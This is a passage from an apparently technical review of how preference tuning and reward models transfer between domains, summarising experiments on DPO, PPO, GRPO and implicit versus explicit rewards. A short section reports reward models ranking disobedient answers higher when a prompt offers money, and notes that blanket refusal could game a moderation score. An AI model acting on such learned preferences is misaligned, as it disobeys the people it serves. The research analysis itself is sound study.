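The inner product $\nabla m_i \cdot \nabla m_j$ measures how much the parameter updates from two pairs overlap. It is positive if the update that separates the two code-review answers also separates the two medical answers, zero if the updates have nothing in common, and negative if they conflict. The subject of a prompt matters only through its effect on these gradients. Optimisers that rescale the gradient for each parameter change the inner product's value, but the overlap between pairs still determines what transfers.

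A toy calculation shows how a trait trained in one subject can transfer to a distant one. Suppose each pair's gradient has two parts. The first has length 1 and points in a direction shared by all subjects, such as claiming no more than the evidence shows. The second has length 3 and points in a direction specific to the pair's subject, such as asking for a missing test run in code review. The inner product of two code-review pairs is then 1 × 1 + 3 × 3 = 10, and the inner product of a code-review pair and a medical pair is 1.

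If the training pairs are spread evenly over three technical subjects, their average inner product with a new code-review pair is (10 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 4. Their average with a medical pair is 1, so the medical margin grows a quarter as fast as the technical margins. If the gradients stay fixed, this ratio holds throughout training, and the medical margin is only 0.75 when the technical margins reach 3. After that it hardly grows, because the weights on the training pairs have fallen below 0.05. The subject-specific features have lowered the loss so much that little gradient remains to strengthen the shared feature.

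The medical margin depends on the number of subjects in the training data. If all the pairs came from code review, it would be 0.3 when the training margins reached 3. With twelve subjects it would be 1.7, because each subject's own features get a smaller share of the updates. Adding pairs from the same three subjects would leave it at 0.75.

Without the shared part, the medical margin would not change. If the better answer in a privacy pair took a firm position where an engineer would hold back, the shared part would point the opposite way. The pair's margin would then fall to −0.75, and tuning would make the model worse at that pair.

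This account depends on whether the model represents the trait the same way across subjects. *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, an earlier paper on the domain-adaptation bound by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, described a good feature representation as a crucial factor in domain adaptation. A language model learns most of that representation before training on the preference pairs. If it already has a common feature for overclaiming, whether about a patch or a drug, 600 pairs can adjust that feature across subjects. The shared feature could also be broader than care about evidence, such as a persona that the model adopts in every conversation.

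### Whether rejected answers help on new prompts

Researchers can measure these inner products in real models. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, used them to separate the two parts of a DPO update, the push towards chosen answers and away from rejected ones. It is less obvious what the model learns from the second part, because that part discourages an answer without specifying what to write instead.

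Wang and colleagues first trained a model to the end and recorded its answers, which they called endpoints, to prompts that were not in the training data. They then returned to checkpoints saved during training and calculated the inner product of each part of the update with the gradient that would make the endpoints more likely. A positive score on this measure means that part of the update was moving the model towards the endpoints. The scores closely tracked the actual change in the endpoints' probability after one step, with a squared correlation near 1.

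Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, was trained on UltraFeedback, a general collection of preference pairs. On new prompts from UltraFeedback, the chosen answers moved the model towards its endpoints, and the rejected answers had no clear effect of this kind. On prompts from HH-RLHF, a separate collection of requests for help, the chosen answers moved the model towards its endpoints early in training and the rejected answers moved it away. Later in training, the rejected answers moved it towards its endpoints and the chosen answers moved it away. The rejected answers had a similar late effect on Qwen3-1.7B, a model from another family.

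A part of the update with a negative score could still be useful. When Wang and colleagues removed either the rejected answers early in training or the chosen answers late in training, the model's win rate fell. They concluded that at each stage, one part of the update leads and the other restrains it. A version of DPO that gradually shifts the emphasis from chosen to rejected answers achieved higher win rates than ordinary DPO on the models they tested.

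This is suggestive evidence that rejected answers help DPO generalise across a near shift. The HH-RLHF prompts are new, but they involve similar tasks and much the same standard of helpfulness. An endpoint is the answer that the final model gives, which may be bad. The scores identify which part of the training led the model to that answer, and only the win rates are evidence of quality. The result also seems specific to DPO. When Wang and colleagues trained the same models by reinforcement learning, the updates that lowered the probability of poor answers kept moving the model away from its endpoints.

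### What the proofs about preference tuning cover

Im and Li (2024), in *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?*, analysed DPO in a case simple enough to solve. Each answer is a single token, and training changes only the model's last layer, which turns its internal representation of the prompt into probabilities for the next token. The inner product between two pairs is then the similarity of their prompts' representations multiplied by a factor that depends on the answers. This factor is 2 if both pairs have the same chosen token and the same rejected token, and 0 if all four tokens differ.

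In this simplified model, training on pairs answered "yes" or "no" could not affect a medical pair answered "supported" or "undecided", however similar the prompts were. Training a full network also changes the earlier layers, so the separation would be incomplete. The calculation still gives one reason a new answer format can block transfer even when the underlying judgement is the same.

Im and Li then assumed that the training data cover $K$ values, such as risk aversion or open-mindedness. They also assumed that each value has its own direction in the model's representation space, at right angles to the others, and that the representations of all prompts share a common component. To check this, they compared Llama-3.1-8B's representations of statements from a set of personas published by Anthropic. Representations of statements from different personas were very similar on average, but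 the similarity dropped to nearly zero once they removed the common component.

Each value has two clusters of examples, one for statements that fit the value and one for statements that oppose it. With $Q$ examples per cluster and a limited amount of training, Im and Li proved that with high probability the error on new examples is at most

$$2KQ^2e^{-Q/45}$$

They calculate that ten values need more than 875 examples each for an error near zero, and that the number needed per value grows with the logarithm of $K$, the number of values. By the same formula, a hundred values would need about 1,000 examples each to bring the limit on the error below 5%. The formula is of no practical use for smaller datasets. With three values and 200 examples of each, the limit is in the thousands.

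The experiments support the trend more than the exact numbers. In models trained on 1 to 16 personas, the margins grew more slowly when there were more personas. In three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, a straight line in $K$ fitted the test error with $R^2$ between 0.95 and 0.99. These experiments included training the whole network, which the proof does not cover.

All of this concerns new statements about values that were in the training data. Im and Li studied only test data from the same distribution as the training data, and leave other cases to future work. We can extend their geometry to an unseen value by assuming that it also has a direction at right angles to the rest. The training examples could then affect the model's answers about that value only through the common component, which is identical in statements for and against it. Training would push the model towards the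 same answer to both, so the model could do no better than chance at telling them apart. Transfer would require the new direction to overlap with one that the model had been trained on.

In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback instead of DPO. Their method relies on stability, which means that replacing one training prompt barely changes how the trained model does on any prompt. If training is stable, the model's results on the training prompts are a reliable guide to its results on new ones. They assumed that an answer's reward is a weighted sum of fixed features and that the true reward is available during training. The second assumption leaves out a major practical risk, which is that a real reward model may score answers badly in an unfamiliar subject.

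They proved an upper limit on the shortfall from the best possible model. The limit shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of training prompts, so ten times as many prompts would cut it to about a third. To reach that rate, ordinary gradient training needs on the order of $n^2$ steps if each step uses all the prompts, and $n^4$ if each step uses one. For 600 prompts, ignoring constants, that is 360,000 steps in the first case and about 130 billion in the second. The experiments were simulations with 24 and 32 features, so they confirm the mathematics but don't test a language model.

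The result depends on an assumption that Li and colleagues call feature coverage, which says that the features of any answer to any prompt lie almost entirely within the range seen in training, and that any part outside it shrinks at least as fast as $1/n$. If medical answers use only features that also vary among the technical answers, such as how strongly a claim is worded, the assumption could hold for medicine too. A feature that appears only in medical answers, such as the weight given to a randomised trial, would remain outside however many technical prompts the company added.

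Li and colleagues also considered a stronger form of coverage, in which the training data vary in every feature direction. With enough prompts, training then recovers the true reward weights exactly. A model with these weights would do well in any subject where the same weights apply, including a distant one. They add that real data often fail this condition because the prompts are not diverse enough. Assuming coverage for a distant subject therefore means assuming most of what a transfer experiment would need to test.

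### Why more subjects may help more than more pairs

In Im and Li's analysis, diversity hurts because the model has to learn every value it will be tested on. But diversity can help on an unseen subject, by making it easier to separate what all subjects share from what is particular to each.

A simple calculation shows how large the benefit might be. Suppose that the right amount of hedging for a given strength of evidence can be placed on a 100-point scale. Each subject's proper level differs from a shared level, with a standard deviation of 10 points between subjects. Each preference pair gives a noisy reading of its subject's level, with a standard deviation of 50, and training amounts to averaging all the readings. With $K$ subjects and $n$ pairs in each, the standard error of the estimated shared level is

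$$\sqrt{\frac{10^2}{K} + \frac{50^2}{Kn}}$$

The second term depends only on the total number of pairs, $Kn$. The first falls only when the number of subjects rises.

| Training data | Total pairs | Error in the shared level | Error for a new subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 subjects, 200 pairs each | 600 | 6.1 | 11.7 |
| 3 subjects, 2,000 pairs each | 6,000 | 5.8 | 11.6 |
| 12 subjects, 50 pairs each | 600 | 3.5 | 10.6 |

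Collecting ten times as many pairs in the same three subjects reduces the error in the shared level by only 0.3 points. No number of pairs from these subjects would bring it below 5.8, because three subjects are too few to average out their differences. Spreading the original 600 pairs over twelve subjects reduces the error by 2.6 points, though the company would need experts in twelve fields.

In the last column, the error for a new subject falls only from 11.7 to 10.6. A new subject, such as medicine, has its own deviation from the shared level, with the same standard deviation of 10. Training on more subjects can teach the model the shared level more accurately, but it cannot reveal that deviation.

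The calculation applies ordinary sampling arithmetic by analogy, using invented standard deviations. It treats training as simple averaging, whereas DPO gives less weight to pairs the model has already learned. It also assumes the subjects are equally represented and the target has the same shared level. Its most important assumption is that the training subjects are random draws from a population of subjects that includes the target. If item noise were much larger or differences between subjects much smaller, extra pairs would matter more and extra subjects less.

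When Ben-David and colleagues extend their theory to several sources, they take the sources as given rather than as random draws. Their bound can improve when a mixture of sources resembles the target more closely than any single source does. On this account, the company's choice of subjects matters, because adding a subject helps if it brings the mixture closer to the target.

The company chose its three subjects because it employs engineers, so they are not random draws. Suppose that technical subjects tend to depart from the shared level together, by a common amount with a standard deviation of 8, and that each also has its own deviation, with a standard deviation of 6. The total variation between subjects is the same as before, because 64 + 36 = 100. With 200 pairs from each of three technical subjects, the error in the shared level is now 9.0. With 50 pairs from each of twelve technical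 subjects, it is still 8.4, and adding more technical subjects could not reduce it below 8.

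## Experiments that train on one domain and test on another

The first experiments to test preference tuning outside its training domain used summaries. Researchers already had a large collection of human comparisons of Reddit post summaries. The CNN/DailyMail dataset pairs news articles with highlights that serve as reference summaries. Researchers could therefore train a model on the Reddit comparisons and test it on news.

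In their 2023 paper on direct preference optimisation (DPO), Rafailov and colleagues tuned a model to summarise Reddit posts and tested it on news articles. They started from a six-billion-parameter model, GPT-J, that had already been trained to imitate Reddit summaries. They tuned it separately with DPO and with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual algorithm for reinforcement learning from human feedback. GPT-4 then compared each model's summaries with reference summaries. DPO won about 61% of the comparisons on Reddit and 36% on news, while PPO won about 57% and 26%. With slightly more random sampling, the news figures fell to 31% and 23%.

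"Direct Preference Optimization" concludes only that DPO may generalise about as well as PPO. DPO's win rate fell from 61% on Reddit posts to 36% on news articles, but this fall does not measure transfer, because the paper gives no news score for the model before DPO training.

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) trained LLaMA 7B on Reddit summaries with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then trained it further using PPO and a reward model. They also tested best-of-16 sampling, in which the SFT model writes sixteen summaries and the reward model picks one. This method uses the reward model without retraining the language model, so it helps separate the effect of the reward model from that of reinforcement learning.

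Best-of-16 did best on both Reddit and news, followed by PPO and then SFT. All three did worse on news, by similar amounts, and Kirk and colleagues concluded that no method generalised particularly better than the others here. Because the drops were similar, PPO's lead over SFT was about as large on news as on Reddit, so most of what the preference stage added carried over. Kirk and colleagues attributed best-of-16's drop to the SFT model that wrote the summaries, since the reward model ranked news summaries almost as accurately as Reddit ones.

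Their second test used models trained to follow machine-generated instructions. On a mixture of instructions from other public datasets, the three methods again had equal gaps, although PPO and best-of-16 did about 3.5 points better in direct comparisons with SFT than they had on the source test. On a harder set of instructions with several steps, which often built on one another, PPO had a much smaller gap than SFT.

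Kirk and colleagues take this as a sign that reinforcement learning helps more as the shift grows, though they call the results mixed once they account for performance in the source domain. The claim depends heavily on that one set of multi-step instructions, which changes the form of the request more than its subject. Kirk and colleagues also mention that PPO models tend to write longer answers. Multi-step instructions need longer answers, so length could explain some of the advantage.

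### Three shifts and five preference methods

Karouzos and colleagues ran a much larger comparison in 2026, with untuned baselines. They used two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. OLMo's training corpus is public, which makes it easier to check whether the model has already seen the test data. They tested each model on three domain shifts: from Reddit to news summaries, from engineering to cooking questions, and from cybercrime to violence. All the data were in English.

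They compared SFT with five preference methods. DPO, KTO and ORPO are offline methods, which learn from a fixed set of answers. KTO doesn't need pairs of answers, only a label marking each answer as desirable or undesirable. ORPO combines imitation of the chosen answer with a penalty on the rejected one, and needs no frozen copy of the model. PPO and GRPO are online methods: the model writes new answers during training, and a reward model scores them. GRPO has the model write several answers to each prompt and compares each answer's score with the group's average.

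GPT-5-nano judged the summaries and forum answers against a human reference, with each pair shown in random order. For forum questions, the reference was the reply that people had preferred. The published win rates have no error bars, so differences of a point or two may be noise.

### From Reddit posts to news articles

Before any tuning, Llama won 45.0% of comparisons on Reddit and 16.0% on news. The table shows its win rates after training only on Reddit, which had about 92,000 preference pairs. Every preference method followed SFT on Reddit, and the last two columns show how much the preference stage added to the SFT model's win rates.

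| Method | Reddit win rate | News win rate | Gap | Added to SFT on Reddit | Added to SFT on news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 59.6 | 36.1 | 23.5 | – | – |
| DPO | 89.9 | 58.1 | 31.8 | 30.3 | 22.0 |
| KTO | 81.1 | 51.1 | 30.0 | 21.5 | 15.0 |
| ORPO | 61.0 | 35.3 | 25.7 | 1.4 | −0.8 |
| PPO | 44.3 | 59.7 | −15.4 | −15.3 | 23.6 |
| GRPO | 62.6 | 58.8 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 22.7 |

Karouzos and colleagues conclude from such figures that offline methods do best in the source domain but transfer poorly, and that GRPO avoids this overspecialisation. DPO's gap between Reddit and news is more than eight times GRPO's, but this is because DPO's win rate on Reddit is 27 points higher. The two methods have almost the same win rate on news, 58.1% and 58.8%. On these figures, a developer who cares only about news would have little reason to prefer either method, and one who cares about both domains would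 choose DPO.

Most of DPO's gap also existed before tuning. The gains from preference tuning on Reddit largely transferred to news with both methods. The gain on news was roughly three-quarters of the gain on Reddit for DPO, and 0.70 of it for KTO.

The same correction applies to SFT. Training on Reddit summaries alone added 20.1 points on news and only 14.6 on Reddit. Karouzos and colleagues call this training brittle because the model still trails by 23.5 points on news.

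PPO's result is harder to interpret because training on rewards for Reddit summaries made the model 15 points worse on Reddit and 24 points better on news. A summarising skill learned on Reddit would probably improve Reddit summaries too. PPO may have pushed the model towards a style that the judge rates highly in summaries of articles and poorly in summaries of forum posts, but the win rates alone cannot confirm this. GRPO shows a milder version of the same pattern, so its small gap is weak evidence that it learned something more general than DPO did.

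### The starting model decides whether there is anything to transfer

OLMo, by contrast, won 40.7% of comparisons on Reddit and 41.7% on news after SFT and DPO on Reddit, compared with 41.8% and 39.1% for the untuned model. The tuned model's win rates in the two domains were close, with news slightly higher, but only because training had almost no effect in either domain.

Karouzos and colleagues also varied the SFT stage, using Reddit summaries, news summaries, a mixture of both, or no SFT. The preferences for DPO always came from the same Reddit source. Subtracting the scores before DPO from the scores after it gives nine measurements of how DPO on Reddit pairs affects news summaries.

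| Model and SFT before DPO | DPO's gain on Reddit | DPO's gain on news | News gain ÷ Reddit gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, none | 40.2 | 22.3 | 0.56 |
| Llama, Reddit | 30.3 | 22.0 | 0.73 |
| Llama, mixture | 26.2 | 11.2 | 0.43 |
| Llama, news then Reddit | 24.7 | 9.2 | 0.37 |
| Llama, news | 1.6 | 1.9 | too small to divide |
| OLMo, none | −0.7 | 1.0 | too small to divide |
| OLMo, Reddit | −2.4 | 2.7 | too small to divide |
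| OLMo, mixture | 46.3 | 26.5 | 0.57 |
| OLMo, news | 51.4 | 22.2 | 0.43 |

The study's most consistent evidence of transfer is that DPO improved news summaries in all six runs where it clearly improved Reddit summaries. The news gains were 9 to 27 points, between a third and three-quarters of the Reddit gains, on two models from different developers. In the other three runs, DPO had little effect in either domain.

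The table does not show why three runs failed. After SFT on news, DPO did almost nothing for Llama but worked very well for OLMo. After SFT on Reddit, the results were reversed. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that Llama needs a round of SFT on Reddit just before DPO to bring it back to the task. Adding that round raised Llama's final win rate on news from 56.8% to 65.6%, but the explanation does not fit OLMo. Only the mixture worked for both models.

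The order of SFT mattered too. Llama won 56.4% of news comparisons after SFT on news and then Reddit, but only 35.2% after SFT on Reddit and then news. The lower result is odd because news came last, and SFT on news alone gave 54.9%. Karouzos and colleagues think the late change of domain damaged the summarising ability the model had gained on Reddit. They report only one result for each order, so an unlucky training run could also explain the drop.

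### From engineering questions to cooking questions

After SFT and DPO on engineering forum questions, Llama's gap (its engineering win rate minus its cooking win rate) was −0.7 points. Tuning raised the engineering win rate from 54.6% to 60.7%, but the cooking win rate only from 61.37% to 61.45%. Karouzos and colleagues describe helpfulness as largely unaffected by the change of domain, and suggest that clear and direct answers are useful on any subject. That may be true, but the tiny gain on cooking provides little support for it.

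SFT alone brought the engineering win rate to 60.74%, and after DPO it was 60.73%, so even the engineering gain did not come from preference tuning. DPO without SFT did improve the engineering answers, but its transfer ratio was only 0.06. That run is the most useful one here for judging transfer, and it suggests that very little occurred.

SFT on human cooking answers raised the cooking win rate by 3.6 points, and SFT on answers from a larger model raised it by 14.7. The model had room to improve on cooking, so a ceiling does not explain why the target score stayed flat.

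SFT on engineering barely changed OLMo's engineering score but raised its cooking score from 57.3% to 64.4%. DPO on engineering pairs then lowered the cooking score to 57.5%. If these figures are more than noise, SFT on one subject helped with another, and preference tuning undid the benefit.

The style of the answers did change. One forum user asked why recipes say to put celery, carrots and onions under a roasting turkey. The untuned Llama's answer was that the vegetables flavour the gravy. After SFT and DPO on engineering questions, its answer was that they stop the bird from sticking and soak up fat that might otherwise smoke or catch fire. When the SFT data also included cooking questions, the answer was about stock and gravy again. The example shows how a habit learned from one subject can carry over to a nearby one without making the answers more helpful, but Karouzos and colleagues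 chose it as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common the change is.

The judge that penalised engineering-style answers had instructions to act as an expert culinary critic and to weigh accuracy and usefulness as well as kitchen language. Under these instructions, the win rate of the model trained on engineering with SFT and DPO fell from 61.45% to 57.62%.

This drop of 3.8 points suggests the ordinary judge had overlooked some of the mismatch. It does not show that tuning made the cooking answers worse, because the untuned model's 61.37% came from the ordinary judge. The human check on the judge does not settle this either, since the volunteers did not have to know anything about cooking.

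### From cybercrime to violence

The safety shift experiments trained models on about 12,300 preference pairs about cybercrime and tested them on prompts about violence and physical harm. An OpenAI moderation classifier scored the answers. In most runs, training barely improved the answers about cybercrime, so we can learn little about transfer from their violence scores.

OLMo with KTO and no SFT was an exception. Its safety score rose 38.6 points on cybercrime, the source domain (from 35.9 to 74.5), and 28.3 points on violence, the target domain (from 48.2 to 76.5). The ratio of target gain to source gain is 0.73, the same as for Llama's DPO stage on summaries. Although both scores rose steeply, the gap between them (source minus target) went from −12.3 to −2.0, which looks like a loss of generalisation.

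One strong run among many weak ones is limited evidence. Refusal could also explain the strong result, because a moderation classifier detects harmful content, and a model that declines every request would pass.

### What data from the target domain adds

Developers often have plenty of prompts from a new domain but no human preferences about the answers. Karouzos and colleagues made synthetic preference pairs for this situation. A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, wrote the chosen answers, and the original human answers became the rejected ones.

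On news, imitating the larger model's summaries worked far better than any training on Reddit. Llama reached 83.4% this way, without any preference stage. Adding DPO lowered the figure to 78.5%, while with KTO and ORPO it was 83.0% and 82.4%. The preference comparisons therefore added nothing, and the improvement came from imitating a stronger writer on relevant material.

The win rates also make this method look better than it is, because training pushed the model towards answers that the judge, GPT-5-nano, was already known to prefer. In a check on 200 synthetic pairs, GPT-5-nano preferred the larger model's answer to the human reference 96.5% of the time on news and 97.5% on cooking. Karouzos and colleagues treat this as proof that the pairs carry a strong signal, but the final test uses the same judge to make the same kind of comparison with a human reference. SFT on human summaries is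 at a disadvantage in this test, because a model that imitates the references perfectly should win only about half of the comparisons against them.

A smaller dataset worked almost as well. With a tenth of the synthetic news data, Llama's news win rates changed very little:

| Method | All synthetic news data | One tenth |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 83.4 | 83.7 |
| DPO | 78.5 | 77.1 |
| KTO | 83.0 | 84.4 |
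| ORPO | 82.4 | 82.6 |

The full news collection has 287,000 examples, so a tenth is still about 29,000. The result shows that most of the data was unnecessary, but not that a few hundred examples would be enough.

In the control with synthetic Reddit pairs, the larger model's writing accounted for 4.8 points of the improvement on news, and the change of domain accounted for another 15.6. The news collection is about three times the size of the Reddit one, so volume might have explained part of the 15.6 points. But with only a tenth of the news data, DPO did 14 points better than with synthetic Reddit data. Karouzos and colleagues are right that relevance mattered more here than volume or the quality of the larger model's writing. But some of that relevance may lie in the rejected answers. In the news pairs these were news reference summaries, the same kind of text that the model's summaries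 were judged against in the test.

Karouzos and colleagues designed each shift to run in one direction, but they also scored the news-only runs on Reddit, which gives a rough test of transfer from news to Reddit. SFT on human news summaries raised Llama's Reddit win rate by 21.2 points, more than the 14.6 points from SFT on Reddit itself. SFT on synthetic news summaries raised its Reddit win rate by 50.7 points and its news win rate by 67.4. Transfer from news to Reddit thus looks at least as strong as transfer from Reddit to news. However, the comparison is not fair, because training on the larger news collection took about three times as many steps. The result with human summaries also did not hold for OLMo, whose Reddit win rate fell by 2.2 points.

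### The loss of variety

A model can win more comparisons in a new domain by writing about everything in the same successful way. To check for this, Kirk and colleagues had each model write sixteen summaries of each of 500 texts and measured how much the wording and meaning varied. The PPO model's summaries of the same text were much more alike than the SFT model's on both measures. Summaries of different texts were also more alike after PPO, but the difference was smaller.

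When Kirk and colleagues increased the penalty for moving away from the SFT model, performance fell, as expected, but the variety of summaries of the same text also fell instead of recovering. They could not say whether better generalisation requires losing some variety or whether current methods are just poor at preserving it.

Karouzos and colleagues repeated the test on news with all their methods. They measured variation in meaning as one minus the average similarity between summaries of the same article, so zero means the summaries all say the same thing. For Llama trained on Reddit alone, the score was 0.46 after SFT, 0.41 after KTO, 0.35 after GRPO, 0.32 after ORPO, 0.24 after DPO and 0.21 after PPO. These figures don't support their argument that online methods preserve variety, at least as a general rule. PPO, which is online, has the lowest score, and KTO, which is offline, keeps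 more variety than PPO or GRPO.

After training on synthetic news data, the online methods kept more variety (0.22 and 0.25) than SFT, DPO, KTO and ORPO, which all fell to 0.07 or 0.08. Some loss of variety is harmless in summaries, since sixteen accurate summaries of one article should agree on the facts. It is more worrying when summaries of unrelated articles share a template. After DPO on synthetic news pairs, Llama's summaries of articles about food trends, tourism on a Greek island and the rules of football all began with what the article discusses, went on to what the author argues or describes, and then added what else the article recommends. This repetition does not lower the win rate, because the judge sees only one article at a time.

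## Reward models tested on unfamiliar text

A tuned model can give poor answers in a new domain because it cannot distinguish good answers from bad ones there, or because it can but still cannot write good ones. A win rate does not separate these two failures. To test for only the first, researchers give a reward model pairs of finished answers from the new domain and count how often the better answer gets the higher score.

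A model can rank answers accurately without being able to write a correct one. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on pairs of routes through a network of points, where only the chosen route visited every point once and returned to the start. On new networks, the model ranked 99.3% of the pairs correctly but could not write any valid routes. High ranking accuracy in medicine would therefore show that a learned preference still works there, but not that the model gives good medical answers.

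### The reward inside a DPO-tuned model

The model in the route experiment had no separate part for scoring. Its scores came from its own probabilities, and any model tuned with DPO contains an implicit reward of this kind:

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta\,h(y)$$

Here $h(y)$ is the log-ratio from the DPO loss, and $\beta$ is the same constant as before. To compute the log-ratio, one runs the prompt and answer through both the tuned model and the frozen copy, sums the log-probabilities each assigns to the answer's tokens, and subtracts the frozen copy's total from the tuned model's. In the code-review pair with log-ratios of +2 and −3 and a $\beta$ of 0.1, the rewards are 0.2 and −0.3, so the model ranks the pair correctly.

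An answer can have a positive reward and still be very unlikely. If tuning raises its probability from one in a billion to seven in a billion, the answer's reward is about 0.2, but the model will practically never write it.

An explicit reward model starts from the same kind of language model but adds a small layer that turns the internal representation of the prompt and answer into one number. Researchers can train both kinds of reward model on the same pairs with the same loss, which makes them easy to compare on new text.

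### Explicit and implicit rewards on new datasets

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, using three models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. They trained each on one of three preference collections. People labeled the pairs in HH-RLHF and Arena (a set of chatbot conversations), and GPT-4 labeled those in UltraFeedback. They tested each reward model on new pairs from its own collection and on five other collections.

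Averaged over the nine combinations of model and training set, the explicit and implicit rewards each ranked about 77% of the familiar pairs correctly. On unfamiliar collections, the explicit rewards averaged 66.3% and the implicit ones 63.5%, and the explicit reward was more accurate in over 90% of comparisons. Lin and colleagues concluded that the implicit reward generalises less well. That is true of these data, but the explicit rewards also lost about 10 points, much more than the 3-point gap between the two.

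The loss depended heavily on the target. The accuracies below are for the explicit rewards built on the smallest model, Gemma-2B. The last column comes from RewardBench, a public collection of test pairs.

| Trained on | UltraFeedback | Arena | HH-RLHF | RewardBench safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 77.7 | 74.4 | 58.0 | 52.4 |
| Arena | 66.2 | 74.1 | 54.2 | 37.7 |
| HH-RLHF | 63.9 | 67.4 | 70.4 | 74.1 |

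Training on UltraFeedback worked as well for Arena as training on Arena itself. Moving to HH-RLHF lowered accuracy by 12 to 16 points, although it too consists of conversations with an assistant. A likely reason is that HH-RLHF's labels favour harmless answers as well as helpful ones, so the standard for a good answer changes more than the subject does. The safety scores fit this explanation. Random guessing would score about 50%, but the reward model trained on Arena scored 37.7%. It had probably learned to favour answers that comply with the request, and in many safety tests the better answer is a refusal.

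The implicit reward trailed the explicit one most, by about 5 points, after training on HH-RLHF and testing on Nectar, another chat collection, and after training on UltraFeedback and testing on WebGPT, a set of researched answers to questions from Reddit. But it beat the explicit reward by about a point after training on Arena and testing on UltraFeedback or Nectar. On RewardBench's reasoning pairs, the Arena-trained implicit reward scored 73.6% and the explicit one 62.0%. Lin and colleagues had no reasoning data in their training sets and do not explain this result.

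### New prompts and new wording

Most of these tests changed the prompts and the answers together. Lin and colleagues also changed each separately, using Gemma-2B. To change the prompts, they trained on comparisons of Reddit summaries and tested on summaries of news articles. To change the answers, they kept UltraFeedback's prompts but had two versions of Llama-3-8B write the answers and GPT-4 judge them. The implicit reward did worse than the explicit one in both cases.

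The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which replacing some words in the answers with random ones cut a reward model's accuracy from 72.3% to 65.7%.

Razin and colleagues tested changes of wording and changes of subject separately. They trained explicit and implicit rewards on UltraFeedback, using six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. To change the wording, they paraphrased the test answers or translated them into French or Spanish. To change the subject, they used pairs from maths and programming. The explicit rewards did better on the reworded answers, but the implicit ones did as well or better on maths and programming.

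A simpler experiment shows why wording matters. Each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and the chosen answer always agreed, using one of four fixed phrasings. Both rewards learned to prefer these answers perfectly. When the same answers were paraphrased, the explicit reward was still right every time, while the implicit reward was right about 2% of the time.

The explicit reward depends on the internal representation of an answer, which is similar for two phrases with the same meaning. The implicit reward depends on the probabilities of particular tokens, and making one token more likely leaves less probability for others that could fill the same place. Training that makes "yes" more likely can make "sure" less likely, and so lower the implicit reward of an answer that means the same as the chosen one.

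The weakness that Lin and colleagues found may therefore come more from phrasing than from distance between subjects. For the company with 600 technical pairs, the model's implicit reward could fail on a reworded code review and still work on some medical claims. A test of that reward in medicine needs paraphrased answers, because otherwise the effect of a change in phrasing could be mistaken for a failure to transfer.

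### What reward models learned instead of the standard

In *Generalization Analogies*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) built 69 pairs of source and target datasets to test which standard a reward model learns. The intended standard was always how well an answer follows the instruction. ChatGPT wrote all or part of most datasets, including many of the rejected answers, which it was told to make subtly bad. In a sample from seven datasets, a student agreed with the labels 93.8% of the time.

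Six of the eight categories involve large but ordinary changes, such as a new skill, a harder version of a task or another language. The other two are probes designed to catch specific wrong rules. In one probe, the chosen answers are the shorter ones in training and the longer ones in the test.

The main model was LLaMA-30B, an open model from Meta. It did well on many of the ordinary changes. For example, after training on Python problems, it ranked 84% of answers about US history correctly. But the untuned model could already rank many answers correctly by picking the one with the lower perplexity, so this score alone doesn't show strong far transfer. Across the ordinary changes, tuning improved on this baseline by only 7% of the accuracy that Clymer and colleagues estimated the model could reach with training on the target.

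After training on general instructions and exam questions, the model failed the probes in several ways. It ranked disobedient answers higher when the prompt offered $100 for disobeying, and it ranked correct answers higher even when the prompt asked for a wrong one. It also favoured answers that repeated common misconceptions or typical human reasoning errors.

One explanation is that the model had learned to favour text that resembles its original training data, where people respond to money and repeat misconceptions. Across all targets, the tuned model made the same choice as the perplexity baseline 70% of the time but followed the intended standard only 66%of the time.

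Clymer and colleagues then tested whether the model had learned from the training pairs to use low perplexity as a shortcut. If so, the model should have relied on the shortcut more when the shortcut worked better on those pairs, but the correlation was only 0.2. They suggest instead that tuning brings out features already common in the original training data, such as the persona of an agreeable human, though they call the evidence for this weak.

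Larger models did better on the ordinary changes but not, on average, on the probes. Clymer and colleagues made a benchmark of 15 difficult shifts and tried other ways of training on it. The best method, Mass Mean Shift, scores answers along a direction in the model's internal activity that separates good examples from bad. It beat the perplexity baseline by 12% of attainable accuracy, while standard tuning beat it by 4%. The largest possible gain was 48%. Mass Mean Shift was still near or below chance on six of the 15 shifts. Standard tuning was more accurate on familiar data (94% against 86%), so a developer who chose by that score would have picked standard tuning, even though it transferred less well.

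### Adding unmarked text from the target domain

Preference training for these reward models included no text from the target domain. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) includes target prompts and answers, but without labels showing which answers were better. Its method, DIAL, trains a language model with two added parts. A reward layer learns from the labeled source pairs in the usual way. A critic learns to tell source text from target text by their internal representations, and estimates the distance between the two groups. Training then adjusts the language model's representations to shrink that distance. If training succeeds, the representations of good answers from both domains end up close together, and so do those of bad answers.

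The table compares DIAL, using the small model Gemma-2b, with two reward models, one trained only on pairs from the source domain and one trained on labeled pairs from the target domain.

| Change from source to target | Source pairs only | DIAL | Marked target pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Korean, Thai or Chinese | 62.1% | 66.1% | 65.9% |
| Formal rewrites to original forum posts | 67.1% | 70.3% | 72.7% |
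| Ten safety examples to the full dataset | 84.5% | 92.0% | 100% |
| Fragments of arguments to whole essays (correlation with human scores) | 0.508 | 0.556 | 0.855 |

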